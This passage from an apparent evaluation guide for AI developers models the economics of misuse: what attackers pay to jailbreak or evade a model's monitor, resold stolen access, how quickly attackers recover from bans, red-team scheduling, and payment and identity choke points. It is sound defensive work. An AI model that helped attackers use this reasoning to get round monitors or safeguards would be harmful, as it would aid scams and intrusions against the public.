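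That figure may be slightly low. The average GPT-4 email took about 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens, which costs about 1.2 cents at the paper's example prices. A cautious evaluator could use a range of 0.2 to 1.2 cents. Even allowing for an email's shorter length, both ends of that range are tiny next to the $2 to $4 that freelancers in the 2015 survey charged for an article of a few hundred words.

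GPT-4 produced a usable email 94 percent of the time, and Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, 60 percent. Failures add little to the cost of generating emails, but a person or program has to pick out the bad ones. If a worker earns $2 an hour and takes ten seconds to check an email, checking it costs more than half a cent, which may be more than it cost to generate. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also argue that the main difficulty is now getting emails past spam filters. An evaluator should therefore reduce the labor cost only for the tasks the model takes over.

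AI could also replace much more expensive labor. If a model could take over a company's network without human help, and each attempt cost $200 at official prices, an attempt would cost as much as two hours of a human expert's time at $100 an hour.

If the $200 cost per attempt came from a test with the model's safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, it would leave out the cost of evading the developer's monitor. A real company's security team might also stop many of the attempts. If only one attempt in five succeeded, each success would cost an average of $1,000, or $100 with resold access at a 90 percent discount. Neither sum would deter a gang that expected a $50,000 ransom, so deterrence for this kind of attack would have to come almost entirely from the difficulty of evading the monitor and the risk of arrest.

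### The cheapest adequate model limits what attackers will pay

The added revenue from a monitored model sets the limit on what an attacker should spend on evading its monitor only if the substitute costs the same to use. If the costs differ, the limit is

added revenue + cost of using the substitute − cost of using the monitored model,

where the last term leaves out the cost of evasion itself.

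Suppose a scammer would earn $2,000 more, before costs, with a monitored model than with an open-weight one. Running the open-weight model costs $300, and the monitored model costs $1,000 at official prices. The scammer should spend at most $1,300 on evading the monitor. If a reseller offers the monitored model for $100, the limit rises to $2,200. Cheap access makes the monitor a more attractive target because the scammer can spend the savings on evading it.

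A better or cheaper substitute lowers the limit. If a new open-weight model closed the revenue gap and still cost $300 to run, the scammer would pay at most $200 to evade the monitor, even with the reseller's discount.

Criminals seem to compare models in this way. Pogorelec reports that Bitsight's researchers saw mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply between February and August 2026, particularly among skilled forum members. Discussion of jailbreaks also grew by about three quarters over the same months, so forum members were still interested in monitored models. Forum posts show what people discuss rather than what they use, and both trends could partly reflect growing interest in AI generally.

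An attacker can also substitute another monitored model. Timm and colleagues found more than hundredfold differences in the cost of defeating safeguards, so an attacker who finds two leading models equally useful will choose the one with weaker protection.

The substitute has to be adequate for the task, which an evaluator can test. If an older model never manages to take over a network, an attacker can't use it for that purpose, and its low price doesn't limit what they would pay to misuse a newer model. For writing romance scams, many models may be good enough. The evaluator should give each candidate model the same task, count the usable results, and include the labor needed to correct the bad ones. For example, a free model whose output takes an hour to correct, at $5 an hour, is more expensive than a $3 model whose output needs no correction.

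The estimate will go out of date quickly. Evading a developer's monitor might be worth $2,200 to an attacker in the spring, but by the autumn attackers may have stopped trying because an open-weight model has caught up with the developer's. The developer's attack statistics would then improve even though the monitor had not.

### How far to trust criminals' prices

Nearly all of the figures for resold access are asking prices, which don't establish what buyers paid or whether the goods worked. Thomas and colleagues found that most large services charged $1 to $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs, while others asked more than $20. They warn that many underground shops are frauds or wildly overpriced, and that researchers have no settled way to tell an inflated price from a real one.

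A seller offered Okta's researchers an account with an AI video company for $40, falsely claiming that it would turn into a paid membership when the free trial ended. The seller had a history of cheating customers, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned him. Sellers also exaggerate what their products do. According to Pogorelec, the seller of a hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys claimed 1,072 findings across 199 computers, but these figures came from the seller's own screen and Bitsight could not check them.

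When Herley and Florêncio published *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* in 2009, open criminal chat channels were full of stolen card numbers and bank logins priced far below the balances they supposedly gave access to. The paper explained why such offers should make researchers suspicious. A thief who could easily withdraw $2,000 would not sell the login for $20. Either the login is worthless or the money is hard to withdraw, so $2,000 is not a sensible measure of what the thief has.

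Herley and Florêncio compare the open channels where criminals trade to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers who expect to be cheated will pay only a low price, so sellers with good merchandise go elsewhere and the cheats remain. They therefore expect two levels of trade. Established criminals deal privately with people they trust, while newcomers use the open channels and lose part of their money to fraud. Forums try to reduce the problem by having trusted members test new products, but that helps only on forums that do it well.

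Resold AI access fits this argument better than stolen bank logins do. A thief can't withdraw money with a stolen AI key and can personally use only a small part of the access it provides, so selling the rest cheaply is a reasonable way to make money before the owner notices. A 90 percent discount on model access is therefore believable, unlike a 99 percent discount on cash. But the argument still gives evaluators a reason for caution, because the open market is where newcomers shop. Experienced attackers may pay less, get better goods or steal their own keys, and none of that appears in advertisements.

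### Turning doubtful prices into ranges

A single figure for each cost line would hide all of this uncertainty. The evaluator can build a range in four steps:

1. Collect several prices for each item, and note whether each comes from a test purchase, a seized record, a wage paid or an advertisement.
2. Divide each price by the fraction of items that work and by the number of uses an item lasts.
3. Take the low end from the cheapest source that has been shown to work, and the high end from a reliable or official source.
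4. Group the prices by the kind of attacker who would pay them.

The last step matters because low prices tend to occur together. Someone who buys resold access pays less for tokens and doesn't have to pay for accounts or proxies. Adding up all the low figures and then all the high ones would give a very wide range, and neither end would describe a plausible attacker.

Suppose an attacker wants to send 10,000 requests that officially cost 2 cents each. The other amounts below are invented, except the 2015 proxy price.

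| Cost line | Buys resold access | Opens own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | $20 | $200 |
| Accounts lost to bans | $0 (seller replaces them) | $100 (50 at $2) |
| Proxies | $0 (included) | $25 |
| Labor at $5 an hour | $50 (10 hours) | $100 (20 hours) |
| Tools | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $170 | $525 |

The evaluator can then change one line at a time. Reported discounts range from 70 to 97 percent, which puts the first attacker's total between $156 and $210. Wages from $1 to $20 an hour put it between $130 and $320. Finding out who does the work and what they earn would therefore be more useful than looking for another reseller's price list, though price lists are much easier to find.

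To judge whether a monitor deters an attacker, the evaluator should first check the low end of the cost range. If the attack loses money even at those costs, uncertainty about prices doesn't change the verdict. If it is profitable at the low end but loses money at the high end, the evaluator should report that the verdict depends on the price and say which cost is responsible. A small test purchase might settle the question, but the evaluator should make one only with legal advice and the AI developer's permission, since buying stolen access would pay the thieves and add to a victim's bill.

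## Measuring how fast attackers adapt

Revenue and cost estimates describe an attack at one point in time. To predict how long a ban or a fix will hold an attacker back, the evaluator also has to estimate two durations. Replacement time is how long an attacker takes to return to its earlier level of operation after a defender's action removes a resource. Adoption time is how long a method takes to come into wide use among attackers after it becomes available. A reseller might replace 1,000 banned accounts in two days, since that takes only money and routine work, yet ignore a new kind of jailbreak for a year because the old one still works. An evaluator who assumed a year for both would wrongly conclude that the ban had put the reseller out of business.

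### Spam after the McColo disconnection

In 2008, much of the world's spam depended on McColo, a hosting company in California. Its servers sent instructions to several major botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) sent more than 75 percent of all spam. Complaints about McColo had achieved little. On November 11, the two companies that connected it to the Internet cut it off after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

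The hijacked computers stayed infected, so the botnets' operators needed new hosting for their control servers but didn't need to infect new computers. The anti-spam organization Spamhaus reported that the computers began sending spam again when McColo regained a connection for a few hours through another provider, Telia.

Spam started to rise again after two weeks. Google (2009), which filtered email for more than 50,000 businesses, found that the seven-day average had returned to its earlier level by the second half of March, a little over four months after the disconnection. eWeek reported a full recovery "five months after the shutdown," apparently counting to the date of its article. It also said that MessageLabs, another email security company, dated the recovery to February, about three months after the disconnection.

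The MegaD botnet recovered much sooner than the total. It was sending large volumes again within four weeks, according to a press release in Dark Reading, *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* (2008). An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular crew will survive a ban should look for figures like MegaD's four weeks. The four months that the total took to recover are more relevant to the overall amount of abuse.

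Even the total can hide changes in who is responsible for it. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam volume recovered although the number of spammers had fallen. An AI developer could see as many harmful requests after a ban as before it and not notice that half of the attackers had left and the others had doubled their output.

### Why estimates of the initial fall ranged from 5 to 90 percent

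Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, put the initial fall at 70 percent. Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60 percent, and noted that others had reported anything from 5 to 90 percent. Differences between email providers could not explain such a wide range. Spamhaus suspected that the low figures came from companies that counted spam after blocklists had removed much of it. If a blocklist was already stopping most of a botnet's messages, the botnet's disappearance barely changed how much spam got past the list.

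Clayton found a bias in the other direction. He examined seven weeks of email at a British Internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages because their recipients did not exist. Afterward it rejected about 50,000 a day for that reason. Rejections of blacklisted senders also fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. Those defenses had worked especially well against the botnets that went offline, so anyone who used them to measure spam would have overestimated the fall.

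A developer that bans the attackers its monitor detects best will face both problems. Suppose known attackers send 6,000 harmful requests a day, and the monitor blocks 95 percent of them. Other attackers send 4,000, and the monitor blocks half. The developer then bans all the known attackers.

| What the developer counts | Before the ban | After the ban | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 10,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
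| Requests the monitor blocks | 7,700 | 2,000 | 74% |
| Requests that get through | 2,300 | 2,000 | 13% |

The number of blocked requests is the easiest of the three measures to collect, and it makes the monitor look most effective. To estimate the other two, staff would have to review a random sample of traffic, including requests that the monitor passed.

Errors in measuring the initial fall also affect estimates of the recovery time. According to eWeek, Google reported that spam grew by an average of 1.2 percent a day in the first quarter of 2009. At that compound rate, recovering from a 60 percent fall takes about 77 days, and recovering from a 70 percent fall takes about 101.

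The evaluator should report both the attackers who recover after a ban and those who have not returned. If six of ten resellers recover within a week and four are still missing after 60 days, averaging only the six would make the ban look almost useless. It also helps to compare the banned activity with a similar kind of abuse that the developer left alone, because demand may have changed for other reasons, such as the end of an election campaign.

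To calculate the attacker's profit, the evaluator needs to know how much output the attacker lost while recovering. If an operation falls to 30 percent of its earlier output and climbs steadily back over 120 days, its average shortfall is 35 percent, which equals 42 days of full output. Counting all 120 days as lost would almost triple the estimated loss.

### Replacement times and scarcity

Defenders took other resources from attackers in the following years, and most recoveries were faster than the one after McColo. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) gives recovery times for two more hosting companies, 3FN and Real Host. The last three rows of the table come from Thomas and colleagues. The scarcity ratings are rough judgments.

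| What attackers lost | Time to recover | How scarce it was |
|---|---|---|
| McColo's hosting, 2008 | Just over four months for total spam | High: few companies would host so many botnets' control servers despite complaints |
| 3FN's hosting, 2009 | Less than a month | Moderate |
| Real Host's hosting, 2009 | Two days | Low: customers probably had alternatives ready |
| MegaD's control servers, 2009 | Within a month | Moderate: new servers took work, but the hijacked computers remained |
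| Twitter accounts held for sale | Sales resumed within two weeks | Low for each account, but sellers had to rebuild their stock |
| Counterfeit sellers' domains | Little delay for sellers with spare domains | Very low: domains were cheap and easy to stockpile |

The security company FireEye took down MegaD in November 2009, a year after the botnet had recovered from the McColo disconnection. MessageLabs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mega-D spam count zeroes out after FireEye botnet takedown*, reported that MegaD's share of spam fell from almost one message in eight to less than 0.1 percent. But the drop did not last. *Insights from the Inside*, by Cho, Caballero and colleagues, describes how they infiltrated the botnet for four months around the takedown. By the time they presented their work, MegaD was sending 15 percent of all spam.

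Twitter suspended a large number of accounts that sellers were holding for sale. Each account was cheap, but losing a whole stock at once interrupted the business, which scattered bans could not do. Sales resumed after two weeks, though a full recovery may have taken longer, since a seller can reopen with few accounts or poor ones.

Seizing domains from sellers of counterfeit goods took about two months to have an effect, and sellers prepared by stockpiling domains. A shop that made $100 a day would have earned $6,000 by the time it lost a domain worth a dollar, and it could reopen at another address almost immediately. The two months measure how fast the defenders acted, so an evaluator who recorded them as the sellers' replacement time would make fast attackers look slow.

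Scarcity does not fully explain the differences in replacement time, because McColo, 3FN and Real Host all supplied hosting. 3FN and Real Host may have carried less spam, leaving less to replace. Spammers also seem to have learned from the McColo shutdown. In eWeek's report, Amanda Kleha of Google suggested that they were building sturdier botnets that sent less, or were holding back capacity to avoid exposing a new host. Replacement time is therefore likely to be longer after the first action of its kind than after later ones, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a successful ban will work as well the second time.

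For AI accounts, replacement time also depends on whether the evaluator measures the customer's loss or the reseller's. A customer whose reseller replaces banned accounts for free might wait ten minutes. The reseller might need three weeks to rebuild its stock after losing 10,000 accounts, and its customers would notice only when the spares ran out. The developer can estimate the customer's delay by recording when the same prompt templates reappear, and the reseller's by recording when its prices and stock return to normal.

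All of these recoveries also happened before language models could do any of the work. AI agents can now do at least some of the routine jobs, such as registering accounts and setting up servers, so the times in the table are better treated as upper limits.

### Why attackers keep using old methods

Attackers who replace a lost server within days may leave a new method unused for years. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the fixed cost of developing an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Their attacker targets a mass of computers and already has an exploit that works on some of them. The number still vulnerable after time *t* is

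*N* · *θ* · e^(−*λt*),

where *N* is the total number of computers, *θ* is the fraction that the exploit worked on at first, and *λ* is the rate at which owners install updates or other protection. Keeping the old exploit in use costs almost nothing. Developing another costs *C*, and each compromised computer earns *r*. The best time to introduce the new exploit is

*T** = (1/*δ*) · ln[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) · Δ*θ* · *N*].

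Here *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δ*θ* is the additional fraction of computers that the new exploit would reach. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is more expensive, and switches sooner if each computer brings in more money or the new exploit reaches more additional computers. The formula also gives a longer wait when computers are updated faster, because the new exploit would lose its victims sooner too. If developing an exploit costs nothing, the model allows for the attacker of traditional security theory, who exploits every available flaw.

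The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests a day, each success earns 50 cents, and the current jailbreak works 80 percent of the time. A new jailbreak that costs $2,000 and works 90 percent of the time would add $5 a day and take 400 days to pay for itself. If the developer's fix cuts the old jailbreak's success rate to 10 percent, the new one would add $40 a day and pay for itself in 50 days.

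Allodi and colleagues tested their model on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They built about 2.3 million observations, each describing an attack, a later attack and the time between them. The later attack was as likely to use a new flaw as the old one only when the two were about 800 days apart. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent used the same exploits.

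The model also predicts that attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, since a second would mostly reach the same computers. The data fit this prediction, with one apparent exception in Internet Explorer 7. Its two exploits had nearly identical code, so the second took almost no extra work to write.

The 800 days are an indirect estimate of how long an attacker needs to adopt a new method. Allodi and colleagues could not observe when anyone introduced an exploit, so they used the gap between attacks instead. The estimate includes attackers who were still using an old exploit long after others had moved on. The researchers also could not tell which attacks came from the same person, and their regression explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how many computers were attacked. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people able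 to write exploits or difficulty finding suppliers.

The study's data date from 2013 or earlier, and AI has since changed the most important term in its model, the cost of finding a new exploit. If a language model reduced the cost of finding a new jailbreak from $2,000 to $50, an attacker who gains $5 a day would recover it in 10 days instead of 400. A good monitor could also make attackers adopt new exploits sooner. The study assumes that attackers can cheaply disguise an old exploit, but if a monitor recognizes every variation of a jailbreak, they have to find a new method or leave. Evaluators should use the study's reasoning but re-estimate the costs for the models they are testing.

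### How quickly criminals took up language models

Criminal forums give some indication of how quickly language models spread as a new method. In their March 2026 forum study, Hughes and colleagues examined 97,895 discussion threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 10, 2025. Software sorted the threads into topics. Two researchers then analyzed 3,203 of them closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. An update added threads up to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290.

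Web spammers, who fill sites with articles to attract search traffic and earn money from advertising, were among the earliest adopters. Discussion of automated articles rose within months of ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues read the posts and concluded that the decline probably reflected success, since people stopped asking for advice once their methods worked. Post counts alone would have suggested that the spammers had given up. The counts also don't measure what share of spam a model wrote.

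Discussion of jailbreaks and resold OpenAI credit increased a few months after discussion of generated articles. Criminals did not widely adopt AI coding tools until January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and even then only skilled people used them effectively. This difference roughly fits the work-averse model. Generated articles fit directly into spammers' existing websites and replaced writing that they had to pay for or do themselves, while coding tools had to compete with ready-made scripts.

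Hughes and colleagues found little disruption of cybercrime overall up to the end of 2025. None of the 11 AI-related topics they tracked had more than 100 new threads in a month. Those counts are too low, because the software failed to assign a topic to 43.7 percent of threads on a set of AI boards, but that error could not hide a large change. A stronger objection is that people who find a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that successful methods usually lead to a trade in tools and guides, which they did not find. They concede some of this trade may have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord.

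The researchers had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. Those threads alone gave a misleading picture, because the model found what the researchers had asked for and missed more common uses. A developer that searches its logs only for the misuse it expects could make the same mistake.

The most useful finding for evaluators is that, after late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models instead. These were slower and less useful, but established jailbreaks keep working on them because nobody updates the downloaded copy. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough trouble and expense to keep newcomers from operating on a large scale, even if people can get around them.

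A jailbreak's lifetime has to be combined with the time needed to find the next one:

fraction of time with a working jailbreak = lifetime / (lifetime + search time).

If a jailbreak lasts 7 days and the search for another takes 14, the attacker can operate a third of the time. Forum complaints mostly describe jailbreaks that people share, which developers can find as easily as criminals can. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private might use it for 60 days and, with the same 14-day search, could operate 81 percent of the time. The evaluator should model attackers who use shared jailbreaks separately from those who keep theirs private.

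Hughes and colleagues found a seller charging $1 for an AI-generated nude image of a real woman. They suggest that changes in the prices of such services could also show whether safeguards are working. Higher demand could raise prices too, so it would be best to compare them with the price of something that safeguards don't affect.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly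 all of them.

This report does not contradict the forum study, because the study's data ended in July and the two sources cover different people. Forums show what ordinary criminals discuss, attempt and complain about, but little about organized gangs. A national security agency sees attacks on the organizations it helps to defend, whoever is behind them, but usually can't tell whether the attackers make money.

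A rise in attacks also doesn't show how many people have adopted AI. If 100 attackers who each made 50 attempts a month start using agents and make 500 each, defenders will see ten times as many attempts with no new attackers. The agency's description of more persistent attacks fits this explanation, though newcomers may have contributed too. Greater attention to AI may also have made victims more likely to report its use.

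Both sources suggest that criminals mainly used AI to do familiar things more cheaply. Such a change can spread faster than a new kind of attack because the attacker already has customers, helpers and the rest of the value chain. The forum study's finding of little disruption reasonably described 2025, but it would be a poor basis for assuming slow adoption in a test planned for 2027.

### Choosing settings for a test

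After a mass ban, the developer should check for recovery at two days, two weeks, one month and four months, which roughly match the Real Host, Twitter seller, MegaD and McColo cases. A single check at two weeks could miss both a reseller who returned on the second day under a different pattern and one who needed three months to return.

Known jailbreaks need more frequent tests. A program can replay them against the monitor every week, along with reworded versions and new ones from public forums, at little cost. A full red-team exercise is much more expensive, but it is worth repeating whenever the developer releases a new model or substantially changes the monitor, and when a fall in the price of access could turn an attacker's loss into a profit. Otherwise, every three months is a reasonable starting point, because the marked rise the British agency found took less than three months to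 appear. If successive tests find little change, the developer can lengthen the interval.

The red team needs enough time to respond to the developer's fixes. A one-day exercise measures an attacker who gives up after the first block. If the developer takes about 5 days to fix a jailbreak and the red team takes about 10 to find another, two rounds take 30 days. The second round is worth running because it shows whether the fix blocked a whole family of jailbreaks or only one wording.

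Red teams usually get new accounts from the developer as soon as they ask, while a real attacker may have to wait. The evaluator can impose the same delay on the red team or add it to the results afterward. If the modeled attacker buys from a reseller with plenty of spare accounts, there should be almost no delay. When the evidence supports a range of replacement times, the evaluator should check whether the verdict holds at the shortest one, just as with the low end of the cost range.

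The evaluator should estimate patching speed from the developer's record of past fixes rather than its target. The time should be measured from the first successful misuse until the fix reaches all users. If staff notice a jailbreak nine days after an attacker starts using it and the fix goes live three days later, the attacker has had 12 days of use, although the staff's records may show a three-day response. The first misuse is often hard to date, but searching old logs for the same technique can give an estimate.

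The developer should then apply fixes at that speed during the exercise, because engineers who know that a red team is at work may repair in an afternoon what would normally take them two weeks. The evaluator could also run the profit calculation for a slow case. If nine out of ten past fixes arrived within 20 days, that case would use 20 days instead of the typical time. A developer with no record could start with one week for jailbreaks shared publicly and two months for private ones. Both numbers are guesses, and the developer should replace them once it has timed a few real cases.

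## Finding the controls outside the model that deter attackers

A reseller of AI access needs accounts and working jailbreaks, but also a way to take payment, somewhere to advertise, and some confidence of not being arrested. A developer or a government can target any of the last three without changing the monitor. An evaluator who ignores them may recommend an expensive improvement to the monitor when a cheaper control would remove more of the attacker's profit. The best measurements of such controls come from two older markets, counterfeit goods and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working.

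### Judging a candidate choke point

A link with few providers and a long replacement time is a good candidate for a control, but the evaluator also needs to check how much money the attacker loses each time the control is applied, how many honest users it would hurt, and who has both the power and a reason to act.

The money lost determines how often a defender has to act:

actions needed per year = yearly profit above the best alternative / damage per action.

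Suppose a reseller makes $100,000 a year more than it could make in its next best business. If each lost payment account costs it $12,000, losing nine a year would remove its financial reason to continue. Seizing web domains that cost the reseller $43 each would have the same effect only if the defender seized more than 2,300 a year.

To judge how a control affects honest users, a developer can calculate how many of them it loses for each attacker it stops. Suppose a million people sign up for an AI service and 10,000 of them are attackers. An identity check stops 6,000 attackers, but 3 percent of the honest people also give up. The developer loses 29,700 honest customers, or about five for each attacker stopped. That might be acceptable for access to a model that can write exploits, but probably not for a general chat assistant.

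The company that can stop an abuse is often not hurt by it. Banks could always have closed spammers' merchant accounts (the accounts through which a business accepts cards), but they earned high fees from those accounts. In 2011 Visa raised its fines for banks that served such sellers, which gave the banks a reason to close the accounts.

### Measuring an effect and spotting displacement

The simplest way to measure a control's effect is to subtract the change in a comparison group that the control didn't touch:

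effect = change in the targeted group − change in the comparison group.

From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google ads warning people who searched for denial-of-service attacks that these were illegal. Only people in the UK saw the ads, so attacks on other countries served as a comparison. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The ads cost only a few thousand pounds. Their apparent effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended, and similar ads in other European countries had mixed results.

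This method overstates the effect if attackers move into the comparison group. Suppose a developer starts asking for identity documents in one country. Harmful requests there fall from 1,000 to 600 a day, while those from a neighboring country rise from 1,000 to 1,300. The formula gives a fall of 700, but the total across both countries fell by only 100. If nothing else changed, 300 of the 400 requests that disappeared from the first country moved to the second.

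The attackers behind the remaining 100 requests may not have been deterred either, since they could be using another company's model or an open-weight one. The developer can't see most of that traffic, but it can compare findings with other developers and check whether resellers have started advertising a different model.

Sales figures help show whether a price rise comes from the control or from demand. A control that makes accounts harder to supply should reduce sales, while stronger demand should increase them. Sellers' complaints are weaker evidence, because a seller may blame the police for a business that was failing anyway, but they can explain a change that is unclear from the numbers alone.

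### What complaints to card networks achieved

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested whether spammers depend on a few banks. Over about two years, the researchers attempted 676 purchases from 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. Of the purchases, 429 succeeded, and card issuers told the researchers which bank and merchant account had received each payment.

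The three banks that dominated the earlier spam study proved replaceable. A Latvian bank closed nearly all of the sellers' accounts in February 2011, and sellers used Azerigazbank much less after the researchers named it. In total, 30 banks processed the purchases, but the number of willing banks stayed small, and 12 handled most of the drug sales.

Losing a merchant account was expensive. Companies that processed payments for risky sellers might charge 10 percent or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent. These processors also commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a seller accused of a crime could lose all the money held. With a 180-day hold, a program with sales of $2 million a month could have $1.2 million at risk. McCoy and colleagues say the sum was often more than $1 million.

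In November 2011 some brand owners began to use this weakness systematically. A brand owner would buy one of its own products from a suspicious site and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the bank and threatened it with fines. The researchers obtained the details of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days.

They then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from a program that had stopped using an account:

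| Next purchase | After 185 accounts without complaints | After 48 accounts with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The table includes only accounts that had gone out of use, so it compares complaints with the other things that end an account, such as a nervous bank or too many refunds. Complaints usually forced sellers to find another bank, and sellers could lose the money held back at the old one. But complaints made little difference to whether sellers got back into business. The software sellers may be an exception. No further purchase succeeded after 38 percent of their accounts with complaints, compared with 18 percent of those without, but the first figure is based on only 16 accounts and the difference could be chance.

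The sellers' messages suggest that the software campaign did more damage than the table shows. In late November one program, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon wrote that all the software programs had closed. That was an exaggeration, but the researchers' own orders also began to fail much more often that month. The complaints were not the only cause, because one of the four banks that most software programs used collapsed at about the same time in an unrelated banking crisis.

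McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it covered every program and targeted each new account as it appeared. Even a bank that specialized in risky customers wouldn't want a seller whose accounts were certain to be shut down. The complaints against drug sellers were less thorough, and the drug business was larger and more profitable. The complaints still hurt those sellers, and one of their affiliates wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm."

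### How the sellers fought back

The brand owners needed test purchases to find the banks, so sellers tried to block them. Fourteen drug programs phoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a photo ID, a scan of the credit card or a prescription, or refused cards from particular issuers. These measures drove away real customers too. After one program started asking for ID, one of its affiliates said only about 10 percent of orders were going through. A few programs turned away all new customers.

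An evaluator should count the sales a seller loses by screening customers as part of the control's effect. If screening costs a seller 30 percent of its $100,000 in monthly sales, the complaints have cost it $30,000 a month in sales, even if its bank account stays open.

Two programs selling counterfeit software kept their banks simply by dropping the complaining company's products. They could continue selling other companies' products because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits, and no other owner did.

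Sellers also lied about what they sold. In 2010, about 90 percent of drug sales carried the correct category code. After Visa singled out those codes for stricter treatment, the share with a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries, rose to almost half and then to about 70 percent. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such arrangements were easy to disrupt because anyone could report them and many banks closed them as soon as they found out.

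### What survives in the age of cryptocurrency

Some of the software sellers who lost their banks tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Their customers were ordinary shoppers who expected to pay by card and could easily go elsewhere.

Customers of an openly illicit service are more willing to change how they pay. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts belonging to booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. According to Vu and colleagues, the booters' revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. The market survived, and police seized dozens of large booters five years later.

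Resellers of AI access take both cryptocurrency and conventional payments. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports on a survey of 100 services that sell access to restricted American models. Forty percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Services also took payment through Chinese systems such as WeChat and Alipay. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in the subject, but its figure implies that most of the services depended on conventional payments.

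Those payments would be a plausible choke point if somebody were willing to block them, but WeChat and Alipay are Chinese and have no obvious reason to enforce an American company's terms of service. A reseller that lost both could also start taking stablecoins, perhaps within a day.

When a reseller is paid in cryptocurrency, there is also no bank holding back part of the revenue, and that held money was much of what made losing a merchant account so costly. If a reseller had sales of $54,000 a month and the bank held back 10 percent for six months, the bank would have up to $32,400 of the reseller's money. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, but a reseller who empties the address every day would lose about one day's sales, or $1,800, and could open another address at once.

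Unlike a reseller's customers, a scammer's victims keep most of their money in bank accounts. If the scammer insists on cryptocurrency, the victim has to buy some first, and the bank or the exchange can delay or question the purchase. The evaluator should therefore find out who handles the last conventional payment in the chain.

### Phone numbers and identity documents

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) followed the market for verified Google accounts for ten months. Its researchers, most of them at Google, bought 4,695 accounts and examined a sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers avoided the cost of phone numbers by using free Internet calling services and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. The price of an account fell by 30 to 40 percent while this worked, and rose again after Google penalized verifications from the phone carriers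 that sellers abused most.

This is good evidence that a platform can raise attackers' costs by rejecting cheap phone numbers, but the amounts are small. A 40 percent increase on a 20-cent account is 8 cents, which is less than two hundredths of a cent per request over 500 requests. That would matter to a spammer whose accounts last for five messages, but hardly at all to someone who uses an AI account heavily for a week.

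Identity documents are harder to supply in bulk. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a verification process for organizations that want to use its most advanced models through its API. The process requires a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. An attacker who loses a verified organization therefore needs another person's ID or has to wait.

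How much a reseller must spend to get past the document check depends on how many requests one verified organization can send. A reseller needs only a few willing people with passports if each organization can send a million requests before anyone notices. But if new organizations are limited to 1,000 requests a day, a reseller that wants to send a million a day needs 1,000 of them. The document check and the usage limit are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

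An intermediary can easily defeat a check on the account holder, as existing country restrictions show. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the use of their models in China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who forward each customer's request to ChatGPT or Claude through accounts registered abroad. The person who writes the prompts is therefore not the person who passed the check. An identity check might still make the reseller's accounts more expensive, but the developer would learn nothing from it about the reseller's customers.

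A developer could measure the check's effect by introducing it in some countries before others and recording what resellers charge for accounts from each. If prices rise only where the check applies, it is raising costs. If prices don't change, resellers have probably found a cheap way around it.

### Two rounds of booter seizures

Booters charge as little as a few dollars a month, and around $20 buys unlimited attacks. Many of their customers are young people who want to knock opponents out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Police have taken large numbers of these sites offline on the same day, so these takedowns are among the best-measured controls on a criminal market.

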